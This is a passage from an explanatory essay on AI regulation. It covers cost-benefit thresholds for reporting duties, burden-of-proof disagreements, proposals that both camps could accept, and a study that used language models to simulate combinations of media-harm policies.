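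Now suppose a reporting duty would cost $200 million and give officials enough warning to prevent the disaster one time in four. It would be worthwhile if the chance of the disaster were above 0.08% ($200 million ÷ $250 billion, a quarter of the disaster's cost). Someone who puts the chance at 0.1% and someone who puts it at 10% would disagree about the licence, but both should support the reporting duty.

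These figures are invented, and the result depends on whether officials use the reports. If officials would catch the danger only one time in 100, the duty would be worthwhile only if the probability of danger were above 2%, the same threshold as for the licence. Understaffing at the regulator can therefore weaken the case for even a cheap rule. Narayanan and Kapoor would also object that nobody can say what the probability is, but people can agree that it is above 0.08% without agreeing on an exact number.

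People also disagree about which mistakes governments can undo. Businesses that have paid to comply with a bad law may lobby to keep it, especially if it deters competitors. But inaction can be irreversible too, because a developer that publishes a model's weights can't recall them. The DNA rules were relatively easy to relax because the agency that issued them could revise them without new legislation. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) argues for similar flexibility in AI rules, including legal definitions that officials can update. But officials can also tighten flexible rules with little warning, as happened to Anthropic in June 2026.

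The two sides also disagree about who bears the burden of proof. Under Casado's position, governments must understand the risk before they act, although companies have much of the relevant data. Bullock (2026) describes the opposite approach, in which governments restrict frontier models until developers can adequately prove that the models are safe. Bengio and colleagues say computer scientists can't yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that a system will avoid particular harmful behaviours. Requiring that level of proof would therefore amount to a ban.

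Winter and Bullock propose that governments avoid heavy rules for now and build the expertise, legal powers and information channels they would need later. They assume this takes so long that a government that starts after the danger is obvious will be too late. They say their measures would place only negligible burdens on companies. That is plausible for whistleblower protection, but their list also includes mandatory government testing, which could delay a release.

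### Duties that both sides could accept

The best evidence of common ground is a joint statement by people who disagree sharply about how quickly AI will advance. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote with three forecasters who expect AI to transform the world within a decade. The forecasters' median dates for AI that can do virtually everything people can were 2030, 2033 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

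Both groups nevertheless want governments to require frontier developers to disclose their safety measures. They also support regular independent audits, stronger protection for whistleblowers, and "safe harbours", which protect outside researchers who test models in good faith. Casper and colleagues favour similar rules. Bommasani and colleagues backed transparency requirements and the reporting of harm after release even in their more cautious 2024 statement.

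This agreement doesn't include everyone who would have to comply, and it leaves difficult details open. In 2024, Bommasani and colleagues wanted more research on which models a transparency rule should cover. Casper and colleagues would accept a crude threshold based on computing power or cost, because a mistake would only create unnecessary paperwork. Officials would also have to define an incident broadly enough to include cases like the hacking of Hugging Face, which SB 53 didn't cover.

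Bengio and colleagues say the new disclosure and incident-reporting rules are too recent to judge.

### Simulating a rule before it exists

Reporting duties produce evidence only once they are in force. In *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026) used language models to try to compare policies before they took effect. They studied three possible harms of generative AI in the media: political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism.

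For each harm, they used three short stories written by GPT-4 and set in the United States about five years in the future. Members of the public had suggested measures in response, such as having news publishers disclose their use of AI. The 31 measures against political manipulation can be combined in 2³¹, or about 2.1 billion, ways. For each combination they tried, a language model rewrote the stories as if the measures were in place. OpenAI's o3-mini then rated the original and rewritten stories from 1 to 5 on how severe the harm was and how many people it affected.

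Each combination received a score:

score = α × harm reduction − β × cost + γ × public support

Policymakers can choose the weights α, β and γ. Harm reduction gives 65% of the weight to severity and 35% to the number of people affected. If those ratings fell by 1.5 points and 1 point respectively, harm reduction would be 0.65 × 1.5 + 0.35 × 1, or about 1.3. The researchers estimated the costs themselves. For public support, they multiplied the priority people gave a measure (1 to 3) by their agreement with it (1 to 7). Disclosure by news publishers scored 2.82 × 7, or 19.74 out of a possible 21. The researchers put these quantities on a common scale before combining them.

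The researchers couldn't test billions of combinations, so they used a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on evolution. For political manipulation, it started with 201 random combinations, mixed parts of the higher-scoring ones, made occasional random changes, and repeated this until it stopped finding improvements.

With equal weights, the search usually chose one or two measures, and the average severity rating fell by 1.28 points. When only harm reduction counted, it chose 11 measures on average, including some that the researchers considered illegal or technically impossible, and severity fell by 1.76 points. About ten extra measures added less than half a point to the reduction. One good measure may account for most of the reduction, or a language model may write a less severe story whenever the prompt mentions a new policy. Rewriting the stories with a deliberately useless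 measure would help distinguish these explanations.

Barnett and colleagues stress that they measured perceived harm reduction, not actual harm reduction. In the larger of their two sets of human ratings, agreement between raters averaged only 0.07, where 1 would be perfect. On a separate set of 18 stories, o3-mini's severity ratings correlated at 0.79 with people's, so the model can roughly imitate public opinion about a story, but the public may be wrong about what a law would do. The researchers also haven't tried the method with policymakers.

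The simulation also can't establish whether companies would comply. If a model rewrote a story about biased hiring software to include compulsory audits, it would probably describe employers carrying them out, but New York's hiring law shows that a regulator can't assume they will. At $60–180 per run, the method is a cheap way to choose measures for a pilot scheme, in which officials would have to record how many companies complied and whether the harm fell.
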